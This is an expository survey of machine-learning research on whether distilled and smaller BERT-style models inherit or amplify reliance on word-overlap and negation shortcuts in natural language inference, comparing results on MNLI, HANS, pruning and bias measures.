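On most training pairs, the overlap rule and the correct rule give the same label. The teacher's top label on these pairs therefore cannot show which rule the teacher uses, although its probabilities sometimes can.

Suppose that two numbers describe each sentence pair. The first, o, is the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. The second, r, is 1 if the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 if it does not. An invented teacher calculates the score 4o + r − 2 and predicts entailment when the score is positive, so it relies mostly on overlap. The student trains on pairs A, B and C:

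| Pair | o | r | Correct label | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Entailment | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | Entailment | 1 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | 0 | Non-entailment | −2 | 0.12 |
| Test pair, as in HANS | 1 | 0 | Non-entailment | 2 | 0.88 |

The teacher labels all three training pairs correctly. A student trained only on those labels could fit them by using r and ignoring overlap, and it would then get the test pair right. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities must also reproduce its higher confidence on A than on B. If the student uses the same kind of formula as the teacher, only the weights 4 and 1 and the constant −2 match the probabilities on all three pairs. It therefore gets the test pair wrong, even though the teacher made no mistakes on the training pairs.

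Ojha, Li and colleagues (2023) give the general version of this argument in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. For a linear classifier with m input features, correct labels only require each score to be on the right side of zero, and many sets of weights satisfy those inequalities. Matching the teacher's exact scores gives an equation for each example, so m + 1 independent examples are enough to make the teacher's weights the only solution.

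The argument assumes a linear model and independent examples. BERT is not linear, and a student with fewer layers may be unable to copy its function exactly. If o and r were always equal in the training data, any two weights that add up to 5 would reproduce the teacher's scores, and we could no longer tell from the probabilities how much the teacher relied on overlap.

### Evidence that students copy how their teachers generalise

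Students reproduce some of their teachers' behavior on inputs they never saw in training. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) studied this in *Transferring Inductive Biases Through Knowledge Distillation*, using teachers and students with different architectures. An inductive bias is a learning algorithm's tendency toward some solutions over others, independent of the data. The researchers trained the students only on the teacher's soft labels, so any effect of changing the teacher had to come through those labels.

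Their language experiment used about 121,000 English sentences. Each model read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. Matching the verb to the nearest noun is a simple shortcut, but it fails on "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must be plural. The researchers compared Transformers, the type of network that BERT belongs to, with LSTMs, an older type that reads words one at a time. They grouped the sentences by number of misleading nouns and averaged accuracy across the groups. The LSTM scored 92.8 percent and the standard Transformer 71.7 percent. These were small models without BERT's pre-training.

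The effect of distillation on overall accuracy was small but went in the expected direction (all figures are percentages):

| Student | No teacher | Transformer teacher | LSTM teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Transformer that sees only earlier words | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| LSTM | 97.7 | 96.8 | 97.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to shortcuts, because a worse teacher made a good student slightly worse. The errors of the Transformer taught by an LSTM on individual sentences also resembled its teacher's more than those of a Transformer trained alone.

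Abnar and colleagues' second experiment used handwritten digits. They trained all the models on ordinary digits and tested them on digits that had been resized or moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, copes well with such changes. A fully connected network has to learn each position separately and copes badly. These are the accuracies in percent:

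| Student | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Resized digits | Moved digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| Fully connected | None | 98.5 | 79.4 | 37.3 |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 98.5 | 83.9 | 39.5 |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 98.8 | 90.4 | 51.0 |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 99.0 | 95.5 | 97.6 |

The fully connected student gained almost 14 points on moved digits when it learned from a convolutional teacher, but only about two from a teacher of its own kind. It had learned something about moved digits from the convolutional teacher's probabilities on ordinary ones. But a student doesn't always inherit its teacher's weakness, because its own architecture can protect it. The convolutional student in the bottom row still scored 97.6 percent on moved digits after learning from a type of network that scores about 37 percent. BERT's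 students have little protection of this kind because they are usually Transformers like their teacher.

Ojha and colleagues found similar copying in larger image classifiers. They trained a teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours so that it would learn to ignore colour. The teacher assigned the same class to an original and a recoloured photograph 92.5 percent of the time. A student trained without a teacher on unaltered photographs did so 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.1 percent for a student distilled on the same photographs through soft labels. The distilled student's score dropped considerably when its teacher was replaced with one that had not trained on altered colours, so distillation in general cannot explain the gain.

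Weaknesses also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made tiny changes to photographs to fool a particular teacher, then showed the images that worked to its students. In one pairing, these images fooled the student 44.2 percent of the time when it had trained alone and 48 to 52 percent of the time when it had learned from that teacher. In another pairing, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independently trained students about equally often, so distillation had not just made students easier to fool in general. The increase was modest and disappeared when a Transformer taught a convolutional network.

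### Inherited errors on rare groups

Shortcuts do most harm on a small part of the data, and average accuracy can hide it. Ojha and colleagues give an example involving social bias, which works by the same mechanism. They trained networks to classify the gender of faces. They chose the racial composition of the student's training set to make a network about equally accurate for every race, and a student trained on that set alone was roughly fair. The teacher's training set had a different composition, which made the teacher more accurate overall but relatively poor on one race. After distillation on the student's own data, the student's overall accuracy improved, but its accuracy on that race improved less, so it became unfair even though training on the same data without the teacher had not made it so.

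This design separates inheritance from shared data much better than most distillation experiments do. A BERT student usually trains on the same sentences as its teacher, so if both rely on overlap, either the soft labels or the sentences could be the cause. The face result shows only that the soft labels can be enough. It also concerns a smaller gain for one group, which is milder than a loss.

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found actual losses. They trained each student with and without a teacher and compared average accuracy with accuracy on the hardest classes, usually in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The "long-tailed" datasets in the table are versions in which some classes have very few examples. The figures are the changes that distillation produced, in percentage points:

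| Data | Teacher and student | Average accuracy | Hardest classes or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | +0.39 | −0.43 (ten worst classes) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-34 | +0.42 | −2.60 (ten worst classes) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | +0.15 | −3.60 (ten worst classes) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56, ResNet-56 | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | ResNet-56, ResNet-56 | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst class) |
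| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | ResNet-56, ResNet-56 | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst class) |
| Adult (records of people) | Random forests | +3.10 | −5.94 (Asian men), −2.38 (Black women) |

Distillation can also help the hardest classes, as it did on ordinary CIFAR-100 and even on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that a class's rarity alone does not predict whether distillation will hurt it, since a network may learn some classes well from a few examples.

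To find the cause, *Teacher's Pet* examines the teacher's margin on long-tailed CIFAR-100. The margin is the probability the teacher gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class, so it is negative when the teacher is wrong. The researchers sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In the five groups with a negative average margin, the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. The two networks had the same architecture, so a difference in capacity cannot explain this result. The researchers describe it as the student amplifying the teacher's errors. The 2022 version of the paper also proves that distillation can harm underrepresented groups in certain regression problems.

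Minority examples in NLI differ from a class with few examples, because MNLI's three labels are balanced and its rare group consists of the high-overlap pairs within the neutral and contradiction classes. The groups in the Adult data are a closer match, since they are defined by features rather than the label. But a random forest, which combines many decision trees, has little in common with BERT. These results make it plausible that a student would lose accuracy on high-overlap exceptions while gaining on MNLI as a whole, but they do not show that this happens.

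### Whether distillation exaggerates the teacher's preferences

Nagarajan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect amplification. They study the "implicit bias" of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. The term refers to a tendency to learn some patterns before others, even when nothing in the training setup explicitly requires it, and not to dataset artifacts.

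Their theorem concerns linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others. An eigendirection is one of these separate directions of variation, and its eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along it. Starting from zero, gradient descent has by time t learned the following share of the final weight along a direction with eigenvalue μ:

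1 − exp(−μt).

Suppose that there are two directions, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.2, and that the teacher stops at time 1. It has learned 86.5 percent of the weight along the first direction but only 18.1 percent along the second. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs, which contain only these shares. After the student has trained for time s, it has learned

(1 − exp(−μs)) · (1 − exp(−μ))

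of the original weight. Multiplying the two factors hurts the weak direction most. At time 1, the student has 74.8 percent of the first weight and 3.3 percent of the second.

The student is behind on both directions, so comparing it with the finished teacher would be unfair. The theorem instead compares it with the teacher at the moment when the teacher had made equal progress along the first direction. The teacher reached 74.8 percent at time 0.69, when it had 12.9 percent of the second weight, about four times as much as the student. The difference shrinks if the student trains for longer:

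| Student's training time | Share of first weight (%) | Share of second weight, student (%) | Share of second weight, teacher at equal progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

According to the theorem, the student's share of the weaker direction is always smaller than the teacher's at equal progress, for any finite training time, but the table shows that this exaggeration can become negligible. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same tendency in small neural networks trained on images, where the theorem does not strictly apply. In two larger image experiments, students still differed from their teachers after about twice the usual training, so the effect may last longer in neural networks than in linear regression.

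The overconfidence they found in many students on language tasks could be another form of exaggeration. To measure it, they fine-tuned RoBERTa models of three sizes on MNLI and three other datasets, and distilled them using soft labels alone. For each test example, they calculated the log-odds that the teacher and the student each gave the teacher's predicted label. They then fitted a line to the quarter of examples on which the teacher was most confident. A slope above 1 means that the student's confidence rises faster than the teacher's.

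The evidence for exaggeration on language is mixed. The slope was above 1 in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and models, but in two of the seven it was only 1.01 and 1.02. In another it was 21.5, which suggests that a straight line was a poor summary there. On MNLI, the slopes were 1.30 from a small teacher to a small student, 1.00 from medium to medium, 1.19 from base to medium and 1.68 from base to small. But the researchers saw no meaningful pattern when they plotted the individual examples for four of the pairings between different sizes, apparently including the one with the slope of 1.68.

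Even if a student were clearly more confident than its teacher, that would not show that it relies more on the shortcut. If the teacher gives an overlapping pair a probability of 0.8 for entailment and the student gives it 0.95, both predict the same label. The student's accuracy on HANS would fall below the teacher's only if it also wrongly predicted entailment for pairs that the teacher got right.

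Nagarajan and colleagues link exaggeration to better generalisation. They randomly changed 20 percent of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a ResNet-56 teacher on them. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, because gradient descent is slow to learn patterns that depend on weak eigendirections. The student, also a ResNet-56, had even lower confidence in them. Because it fitted less of the noise, it scored 72.7 percent on the test set, compared with the teacher's 69.8 percent. They found less benefit in language tasks. When a RoBERTa model taught a copy of itself, test accuracy rose in only one of six cases, from 90.4 to 91.0 percent on film reviews.

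The experiment with wrong labels suggests how the same process could strengthen a shortcut. A few hundred exceptions to the overlap rule may look much like annotators' mistakes, since both contradict a pattern that usually holds. A student that filters out more label noise might therefore filter out the exceptions too. But this argument also assumes that overlap corresponds to a strong eigendirection and that the exceptions depend on weak ones, which the theorem does not establish. Eigendirections depend on how the inputs vary and not on the labels, so a cue can predict the label well while accounting for little of the variation in the inputs. BERT's internal features also change during fine-tuning, unlike the fixed inputs in the theorem. If the correct rule corresponded to the stronger direction, distillation would favour it over the shortcut.

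### The cues in the distillation data

The invented linear example did not settle what happens when the shortcut and the correct feature always occur together. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested a similar case in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, using strings of zeros and ones. The correct label depended on whether one group of bits contained an odd or even number of ones (its parity), and other bits in the string determined which group to use. This rule is hard to learn, but the researchers then gave the student an easy shortcut by adding a few bits whose parity could match the label.

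The teacher had learned only the hard rule, so it had no shortcut to pass on. The researchers distilled students on datasets in which different shares of the examples contained the easy cue, and tested them on strings in which the cue was random. The students always learned the hard rule unless every distillation example contained the cue, in which case they never learned it. As the share of examples with the cue rose, they needed more training to reach the same accuracy. Both a simple network and a small Transformer behaved this way.

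A student can therefore learn the shortcut even when its teacher follows the correct rule. If the cue is always present, the teacher's outputs fit both rules and the student learns the easier one. MNLI contains counterexamples to the overlap rule, so the case where the student can never learn the correct rule does not apply directly. The slower learning might still apply if the student trains for only a few epochs.

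Wu and colleagues also built a set of images containing up to three cues to the label: a photograph of an object, a picture of an item of clothing matched to the same label, and a patch of random pixels whose position indicated the label. The teacher and student were identical networks, and the student trained only on soft labels. When both training sets contained the patch, the student learned to use it almost perfectly and largely ignored the pictures. The teacher also relied mainly on the patch, so this result alone doesn't show whether the student copied the teacher or learned the easy cue independently.

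Another of their results does separate them. When the distillation data contained the clothing picture alongside a cue the teacher used, the student could learn to classify by clothing, although the teacher never had. The teacher produced correct labels from its own cue, and the student learned to predict those labels from the clothing. A student can thus acquire a shortcut during distillation that it could not have inherited, because standard distillation rewards it for matching the teacher's outputs on the data, however it arrives at them.

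Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other datasets or kinds of data. The gap in difficulty between the easy and hard rules in their experiments may also be much larger than the gap between overlap and word order for a pre-trained BERT, which already represents a good deal of syntax.

### Students that do not match their teachers

Students often fail to imitate their teachers well, though the inheritance view assumes that they do. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them exactly. They argue that distillation often transfers very little knowledge.

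In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 teacher into a ResNet-56 student on CIFAR-100, giving the student additional artificial images labelled by the teacher. As they added more of these images, the student matched its teacher more closely but became less accurate on the test set. Some of the usual benefit of distillation must therefore come from something other than faithful copying. With larger models, students that matched their teachers more closely were also more accurate.

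Agreement on ordinary test data is a poor measure of whether students copy their teacher's shortcuts. Ojha and colleagues confirmed on ImageNet that distillation hardly increases agreement between student and teacher on ordinary photographs, but they found that it usually increases agreement on altered images, such as sketches and outlines. In one pairing, a student trained alone agreed with the teacher on 12 percent of the outlines, and some distillation methods raised this to at least 30 percent.

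They suggest that the difference arises because agreement had more room to increase on sketches than on ordinary photographs. A student trained alone already agreed with the teacher at least 75 percent of the time on photographs, because both were usually right, but at most 40 percent of the time on sketches. Tests for shortcuts also use unusual data, on which two accurate models can disagree, so an experiment that measures agreement only on ordinary test data could miss an inherited shortcut.

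The same problem arises in NLI, where McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models scored almost the same on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. A student could agree with its teacher on most of MNLI and still rely on overlap much more or much less. The experiments on copying and amplification described here used images, bit strings or tables of personal data, except for Abnar and colleagues' work on verbs and Nagarajan and colleagues' measurements of confidence. None of them measured how much a BERT student relies on overlap, which requires comparing the HANS scores of students trained with and without a teacher.

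## The view that small models learn the same shortcuts from the data

The rival explanation is that a small model fine-tuned on MNLI's labels would rely on word overlap even without a teacher, because complete overlap nearly always goes with entailment in the training data and a small model has trouble learning anything subtler. A distilled student would then resemble its teacher because both trained on the same sentences.

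If so, small models without a teacher should do about as badly on HANS as distilled models of the same size.

### Model size and HANS

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT models of six sizes on MNLI's labels. The four smallest were Turc and colleagues' models, which never had a teacher. The researchers used two training set-ups, the standard training program from the Hugging Face software library and a program of their own, which ran for four epochs. They also tested ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer. These are average accuracies in percent, with the two halves of HANS counted equally:

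| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | MNLI, standard program | HANS, standard program | MNLI, own program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 4.4 | 2 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 67.4 | 50.0 |
| BERT-Mini | 11.3 | 4 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT-Small | 29.1 | 4 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 78.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-Medium | 41.7 | 8 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 80.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 12 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 69.0 |
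| BERT-large | 340 | 24 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 86.5 | 77.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 12 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 24 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 85.5 | 70.5 |

Accuracy on MNLI rises by 13 to 15 points from BERT-Tiny to BERT-Medium, while accuracy on HANS stays within about two points of 50 percent. Almost none of what the larger of these models learn about MNLI helps on HANS. This fits the view that small models pick up the shortcut from the data alone.

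BERT-base scores 54 percent on HANS in one set-up and 69 percent in the other, although its MNLI scores are almost identical. Its lead over BERT-Medium is therefore 3 points in the first set-up and 17 in the second. Bhargava and colleagues rule out a difference in architecture and stress that good results on HANS require longer fine-tuning. The small models gained nothing comparable from the second set-up, but four epochs may be too few for them. Tu and colleagues found that even BERT-base kept improving on HANS until about the tenth epoch.

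Depth fits the results better than parameter count, which does not separate the models that improve from those that do not. Every model in the table with at least 12 layers scores above the small models, and none with eight or fewer does. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-Mini but scores 17 points higher on HANS in the second set-up. ALBERT was also pre-trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

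The benefit of size also varies by task. Bandel and colleagues tested ELECTRA models on deciding whether a passage answers a question, using pairs that share many words. After six epochs, the gap between examples that fit the overlap heuristic and examples that contradict it was 35.9 points for the base model and 18.8 for the large one. For RoBERTa on paraphrases, however, the gap was slightly wider for the large model, at 70.9 points against 68.2 for the base model.

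Another experiment suggests why a weak model might fall back on overlap. Bhargava and colleagues took training pairs for which BERT-base had given the correct label a low probability throughout training. They damaged 30 percent of the content words by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing characters. Accuracy on the entailment pairs rose by 18 to 36 points and accuracy on the contradictions fell by 10 to 29, even though the damage reduced the overlap between the sentences and so might be expected to make predictions of entailment less common. The researchers suggest that a model that cannot recognise subtler patterns may default to whatever overlap remains. A small model might do the same with undamaged sentences, but this experiment used only BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

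### A tiny model as a bias detector

A model can average 50 percent on HANS by guessing or by always predicting entailment. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports accuracy on entailment and non-entailment pairs separately for BERT-Tiny, which the paper calls TinyBERT. Averaged over six runs, the model was right on 99.8 percent of the entailment pairs and 0.44 percent of the others. BERT-base, fine-tuned the same way, scored 98.1 and 26.7 percent. BERT-Tiny therefore almost always follows the heuristics, which it learned from the labels alone.

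The paper turns this weakness into a tool. If a tiny model learns mainly shortcuts, its confident mistakes on the training data should point to the minority examples, even when nobody knows in advance what the shortcuts are. To check this, the researchers sorted by hand 1,000 training pairs that BERT-Tiny had got wrong with high confidence:

| BERT-Tiny's wrong prediction | Share of the 1,000 errors (%) | Share that also had the expected cue (%) |
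|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 51 | 43 (five or more words in common) |
| Contradiction | 46 | 43 (negation in the hypothesis) |
| Neutral | 3 | – |

Two known cues account for 86 percent of these errors. In one error, the premise is "Conservatives concede that some safety net may be necessary" and the hypothesis replaces "Conservatives" with "Democrats". BERT-Tiny predicted entailment, but the correct label is neutral. The detector may also reveal unexpected cues, since the researchers noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction. They then used BERT-Tiny's mistakes to train a less biased BERT-base with a product of experts.

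The 1,000 pairs are a selected sample, so they do not show how BERT-Tiny classifies ordinary sentences. On MNLI's hard pairs, BERT-Tiny was right 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 77.0 percent for BERT-base. A hypothesis-only classifier fails on these pairs, so BERT-Tiny must use something from the premise, but that could still be word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis.

### Negation and the worst-group score

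BERT-Tiny and BERT-Medium both score about 50 percent on HANS, so HANS cannot show whether BERT-Tiny relies more on shortcuts. A test based on negation gives a clearer ranking. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) divides MNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In its training set of about 206,000 pairs, 76 percent of the hypotheses with one of these words are contradictions. A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will do badly on the other 24 percent.

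They fine-tuned each model for up to five epochs with five seeds and reported the accuracy on whichever group came out worst (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst group | Worst group, contradiction or neutral only | Worst group, entailment or neutral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.6 | 64.1 | 67.8 | 84.5 |
| DistilBERT | 80.1 | 58.4 | 62.0 | 83.9 |
| BERT-Medium | 79.0 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 81.6 |
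| BERT-Small | 75.9 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 82.6 |
| BERT-Mini | 72.6 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 80.4 |
| BERT-Tiny | 64.9 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 68.4 |

From BERT-base to BERT-Tiny, average accuracy falls by 18 points and worst-group accuracy by 45. The last two columns, which come from versions of the task with only two labels, help explain the fall. When the choice is between contradiction and neutral, BERT-Tiny gets only 14.1 percent of its worst group right, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When contradiction is not an option, its worst-group accuracy is 68.4 percent. This contrast points to a rule linking negation with contradiction, since general weakness would not produce it.

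Gee and colleagues describe Turc and colleagues' small models as distilled, but these models had no teacher. Their results therefore support the view that small models can learn the shortcuts from the data alone. The results for the six-layer TinyBERT, which did have a teacher, are harder to interpret. It scored 72.7 percent on its worst group, higher than BERT-base, but Gee and colleagues suspect that the released model had already had some training on MNLI. When they repeated the general distillation themselves, the resulting model scored 54.0 percent.

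On another dataset, CivilComments, smaller models appeared less biased. The task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and Gee and colleagues grouped the comments by label and by whether they mention a demographic group such as women or Muslims. BERT-base scored 52.2 percent on its worst group and BERT-Mini scored 56.5. The researchers suggest that BERT-base overfits this dataset. But most small models improved on toxic comments both with and without such a mention, so they may have just predicted "toxic" more often. That would raise the worst-group score without changing how much the models relied on the mentions.

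### Six-layer models with and without a teacher

The size series does not include distilled models. Du and colleagues compared distilled and undistilled models in a 2021 study, published in 2023. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, MiniLM and two undistilled models, all with six layers and 66 million parameters. One undistilled model consists of the first six layers of BERT-base, and the other was pre-trained from scratch. They trained every model for five epochs on the labels alone and averaged each score over three runs.

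The distillation here was task-agnostic, so DistilBERT and MiniLM cannot have copied a fine-tuned teacher's link between overlap and entailment. If they rely on that link, they learned it during their own fine-tuning.

The three tasks were NLI, fact-checking with FEVER and paraphrase detection with Quora Question Pairs (QQP). FEVER has two versions of the symmetric test set, and PAWS has one test set made from Quora questions and another made from Wikipedia sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent:

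| Test set | BERT-base | DistilBERT | MiniLM | First six layers of BERT-base | Six layers, pre-trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| HANS | 59.8 | 51.2 | 51.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| FEVER | 86.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| FEVER, symmetric 1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
| FEVER, symmetric 2 | 64.5 | 60.4 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
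| PAWS, Wikipedia | 48.9 | 48.1 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| PAWS, Quora | 34.7 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 33.9 |

On HANS, all four small models score about 8 points below BERT-base but within one point of each other. On MNLI, they score only 1 to 3 points below it. Having a teacher in pre-training therefore affects the HANS score far less than having six layers instead of twelve, as expected if small models learn the shortcuts from the data.

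### Pruning

Researchers can also shrink BERT by pruning, which removes parts of the network instead of training a new one. Du and colleagues removed the weights closest to zero in stages while fine-tuning on the labels, again without a teacher's outputs. These are the results for NLI, with accuracy in percent:

| Share of weights removed (%) | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.2 | 59.8 |
| 20 | 84.4 | 55.5 |
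| 40 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
| 60 | 83.4 | 52.8 |
| 70 | 81.8 | 52.2 |

With 40 percent of its weights removed, the pruned model was almost as accurate as BERT-base on MNLI but 5 points worse on HANS. The accuracy gap between MNLI's easy and hard pairs also grew, from 16.1 points with 40 percent removed to 22.7 points with 85 percent removed. Removing 28 of BERT-base's 144 attention heads had a similar effect. MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84 percent, while HANS accuracy fell to between 53.7 and 55.5 percent.

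Other experiments have had different results. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, pruned a fine-tuned BERT-base and found slightly better results on HANS and PAWS than with the full model, averaged over four runs. They suggest that pruning may remove some of the parameters that encode the bias. They also trained for longer when pruning than when fine-tuning the full model, which may explain the improvement on HANS, where longer training is known to help. When Gee and colleagues removed 40 percent of individual weights, worst-group accuracy on MNLI's negation groups rose from 64.1 to 67.3 percent. It fell sharply, to 40.3 percent, only when they removed 80 percent.

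Liu and colleagues did better still when they used a debiasing loss to choose which weights to remove, even without changing the remaining weights. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT thus contains a smaller network that relies less on the shortcut. This is evidence against the strongest version of the data explanation, in which small networks cannot represent anything better. A small network trained from the start on MNLI might still not find such a solution.

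In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) suggest why smaller networks might learn only the shortcut. They fine-tuned a BERT model until it did fairly well on some of HANS's constructions, then removed attention heads while keeping its predictions as close as possible to the full model's. With half of the components removed, accuracy on MNLI stayed within 3 points of the original, but accuracy on HANS sentences with a clause introduced by "if" ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent across 12 pruned versions of the same model. With 70 percent removed, MLNI accuracy was still 74 to 76 percent, but almost all the pruned networks followed the heuristics on nearly every construction.

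Nine attention heads survived in all the pruned networks, and four of them linked words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. These nine were already in place before BERT began to improve on HANS. As it improved, the number of components needed to reproduce its HANS accuracy grew, while the number needed for MNLI hardly changed. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple features and then adds heads that build on them to handle the exceptions. A network with few components might be able to learn only the simple features.

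The pruning method resembles distillation because it used the full model's predictions as the target. The pruned networks lost the exceptions even though the full model had learned many of them. A small network can therefore end up more biased than the model it imitates without copying any of that model's mistakes. However, all these networks came from one large BERT, and a model that is small from the start may develop differently.

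### The relative bias measure and the floor on HANS

Du and colleagues combine the two kinds of accuracy into a single number for each compressed model. If D is accuracy on the ordinary development set and O is accuracy on the out-of-distribution set, then

relative bias = [(D − O) / D for the compressed model] / [(D − O) / D for BERT-base].

A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy than BERT-base does. For the model with 40 percent of its weights removed, the calculation on MNLI and HANS is:

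- pruned model: (84.0 − 54.7) / 84.0 = 0.349
- BERT-base: (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290
- relative bias: 0.349 / 0.290 = 1.204 (before rounding the two shares)

The measure works reasonably well here because the two models have nearly the same accuracy on MNLI. It becomes misleading when a model approaches the floor on HANS. That floor is 50 percent, the score of a model that always follows the heuristics. At the floor, relative bias depends only on MNLI accuracy, so a model that gets worse at MNLI appears less biased.

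In the pruning results, when the share of weights removed rises from 60 to 70 percent, HANS accuracy falls from 52.8 to 52.2 percent. Relative bias still improves, from 1.266 to 1.249, because MNLI accuracy falls by more.

BERT-Tiny is an extreme case. *Learning from others' mistakes* reports that it scores 66.9 percent on MNLI and averages 50.1 percent on HANS, compared with 84.5 and 62.4 percent for BERT-base. The formula gives BERT-Tiny a relative bias of 0.96, which would make it slightly less biased than BERT-base, even though it predicts entailment for nearly every HANS pair. Bandel and colleagues' measure, accuracy on the entailment pairs minus accuracy on the others, gives 99 points for BERT-Tiny and 71 for BERT-base.

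The floor also limits what HANS results can show about teachers. DistilBERT scores 51.2 percent, so a similar model could hardly average much lower, even if some form of distillation made it far more biased. The other test sets have a similar problem. DistilBERT's 51.9 percent on the first symmetric FEVER set is close to chance, and MiniLM's 31.0 percent on the Quora pairs in PAWS is about what a model would score by always answering "paraphrase".

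### The higher relative bias of the distilled models

Du and colleagues' results include some evidence against the data explanation. Averaged over the three tasks, the two distilled models have a higher relative bias than the two undistilled ones:

| Model | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
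| First six layers of BERT-base | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pre-trained separately | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |

Calculating the MNLI values from the paper's accuracies gives slightly higher results for three of the models, by at most 0.015, but the same order. All four models are the same size, so Du and colleagues conclude that low capacity cannot fully explain the bias and that compression itself "plays a significant role".

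The differences between the models vary by task, which the average doesn't show. The distilled models are more biased on MNLI but less biased than both undistilled models on QQP. On FEVER, DistilBERT has the highest value, while MiniLM falls between the two undistilled models. The overall difference between DistilBERT and the truncated BERT is only 0.004.

Much of the difference in relative bias on MNLI is a floor effect. The distilled models are more accurate on MNLI, and when HANS scores are near the floor, higher MNLI accuracy alone raises relative bias. If all four models had scored 51.6 percent on HANS, their average, the distilled pair's relative bias would still have been about 0.04 higher than the undistilled pair's, compared with the actual difference of about 0.06.

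Three runs per model are enough to detect a difference of one point on HANS if the six-layer models are as stable as the small BERTs. Models that score near the floor vary much less between runs than BERT-base, whose scores on one part of HANS ranged from 5 to 55 percent across McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation on HANS was at most 0.4 points for the four small BERTs, compared with 0.8 or 4 points for BERT-base, depending on the set-up.

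Having only three runs is a bigger problem for BERT-base, because every relative bias depends on its score. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Moving BERT-base's HANS score up or down by that amount would put DistilBERT's relative bias anywhere from about 1.19 to 1.44. The ranking of the small models would stay the same, but the size of their disadvantage is uncertain.

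The FEVER test sets are also small. Each symmetric set has 712 pairs, so the separately pre-trained model's 2.8-point lead over DistilBERT on the first version amounts to about 20 pairs.

Repeating the fine-tuning also cannot show how much the results depend on the particular pre-trained model. The comparison includes only two distilled and two undistilled models, each pre-trained once, and they differ in more than whether they had a teacher. Three fine-tuning runs are enough to show that all four do much worse than BERT-base on HANS, but not that distillation caused the small differences between them.

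Even a real difference would not mean the students had inherited the shortcut, because their teacher never learned it. Imitating BERT during pre-training might instead have made it easier for the students to extract word overlap, or harder to extract word order, so that fine-tuning on the same labels favoured the shortcut more strongly. Du and colleagues did not measure how easily the models could extract either feature.

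## Whether having a teacher makes a small model more or less biased

The teacher of DistilBERT and MiniLM had not been fine-tuned, so researchers have to distil a student from a fine-tuned teacher to see how such a teacher affects the student's shortcuts. Some compare the student with its teacher, and others compare it with a model of the same size that had no teacher. The two comparisons can give opposite answers about whether the student is more or less biased.

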